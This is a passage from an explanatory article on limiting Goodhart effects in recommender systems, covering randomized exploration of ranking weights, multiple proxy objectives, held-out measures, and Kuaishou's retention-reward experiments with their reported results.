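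Members randomly assigned to the bigger button liked 4 more songs than the holdout group but stayed at the same rate, so the slope of retention on likes for that change is zero. A service that learns its proxy from experiments uses this comparison, while an ordinary refit mixes it with the much larger differences between people.

### Randomizing what members see

Randomized exploration helps with causal Goodhart because hidden causes, such as a member's free time, can't influence which title the member sees when it is chosen at random. The resulting data also add viewers for rarely shown titles, which helps with regressional Goodhart, and fill gaps in the log, which helps with extremal Goodhart. But exploration shows the effect of a recommendation, not the effect of the likes that follow it, so a score built on likes can still be wrong. It also doesn't stop studios from learning what the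 score rewards.

Exploration gives members worse recommendations. If the service randomizes single titles, detecting a 0.01-point effect on retention would also take about 250 million members per group. Jeunen and colleagues instead randomized ranking weights, which affect everything a user sees.

They also advise against drawing the weights uniformly from a range around the current ones. With eight weights, only about 17% of uniform draws keep every weight within the central 80% of its range, so most of the data come from near an edge. A common estimator also divides by a quantity that shrinks as a policy moves outside the range, so training could raise the estimate by moving the policy that way, without any evidence of a better outcome. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution avoids or reduces both problems.

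To make exploration safer, *AURO* generates several unusual actions that might turn out well and picks the one with the highest average predicted value. In a simulator, removing exploration increased users' average return time from 1.53 to 1.87 days. But the safeguard depends on learned predictions, so it won't reject an action whose value all the predictors overestimate.

### Using several proxies at once

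A policy that must raise likes, survey ratings and return visits together has fewer shortcuts than one that must raise only likes. Using several proxies therefore helps with adversarial Goodhart, and with causal Goodhart when one proxy misses a harmful side effect. It doesn't help when the proxies share a cause. For example, free time raises likes, hours watched and the size of a member's library, so all three can be wrong in the same direction.

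*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes adding questionnaire answers to the training of a short-video recommender. In seven-day tests, seven-day retention, watch time and questionnaire-based satisfaction all improved. This makes it less likely that the recommender was exploiting one measure at the expense of the others, but a week is too short to tell whether the gain in retention lasts.

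Using more proxies also creates more conflicts between them. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) notes that there may be no policy that is best on every objective, and proposes showing a varied set of policies to a person who chooses among them. Liu and colleagues point out that a few proxies may not represent all the ways a reward can be wrong, while using many would greatly lengthen training.

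Keeping some measures out of training is worthwhile because a measure that the policy learns to raise is no longer an independent check. Wantedly tracked whether companies left the service, in case recommendations that kept job seekers drove employers away. Such a measure also showed the fall in views of new videos under Kuaishou's OneRec-V2, which was 36.7% in the Lite app.

### Rewarding return visits directly

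*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* describes a Kuaishou system that rewards its policy when users return quickly, instead of using a learned retention score. The policy chooses eight ranking weights for every request. Rewarding quick returns avoids assuming that likes or topic diversity lead to retention, but the reward arrives hours later, depends on much besides the recommendations, and applies to a whole session at once.

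To reduce the noise, the Kuaishou team divides each user's actual return time by a predicted one and caps the ratio at 3. If the predicted time is 2 hours for one user and 5 for another, a return after 4 hours is slow for the first (a ratio of 2) and quick for the second (0.8). The team also trains separate policies for more and less active users, so that the habits of the most active don't dominate.

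To assign credit for later returns, the system trains a critic network to predict future return times from the current situation and the chosen weights. The policy then learns to choose weights for which the critic predicts better return times. The critic is again a learned score that training can exploit, although a steady supply of real return times keeps correcting it. The team also adds watch time and interactions as helper rewards, because learning from returns alone was inefficient.

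Each later visit counts 5% less than the one before, so the policy's effective horizon is about 20 visits, or about a week for someone who opens the app three times a day.

The live experiment is among the longest published for any retention reward. The gains over an automated search for ranking weights grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off.

| Outcome | Gain after day 100 |
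|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

A one-month test would have missed most of this. The team doesn't explain the sharp rise, so it is unclear whether another service should expect one. *AURO* later improved seven-day retention by 0.138 per thousand over this system in a two-week test, with a margin of 0.089.

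*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* shows why Kuaishou keeps the helper rewards. Its system multiplies a reward for returning quickly by a factor that grows with immediate engagement:

$$R = R_{\text{return}} \cdot \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_t r_t\Big).$$

In a simulator, dropping the engagement factor made users take 4.7% longer to return and cut the click rate by 45%. Changing $\alpha$ from 1 in either direction also lengthened the return time. Some engagement reward helped the policy find what brought people back, but too much shifted its optimization away from that goal.

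In live tests at two stages of the ranking system, watch time rose by 0.558% at the first stage and 0.224% at the second. The small gain in next-day retention mentioned earlier came from the first stage. The 0.002% rise in retention at the second was not statistically significant.

Direct rewards would be harder for the streaming service to use because of its 90-day wait. It could reward the next visit instead, but then it would have to check whether members who come back sooner because of the new policy also keep their subscriptions.
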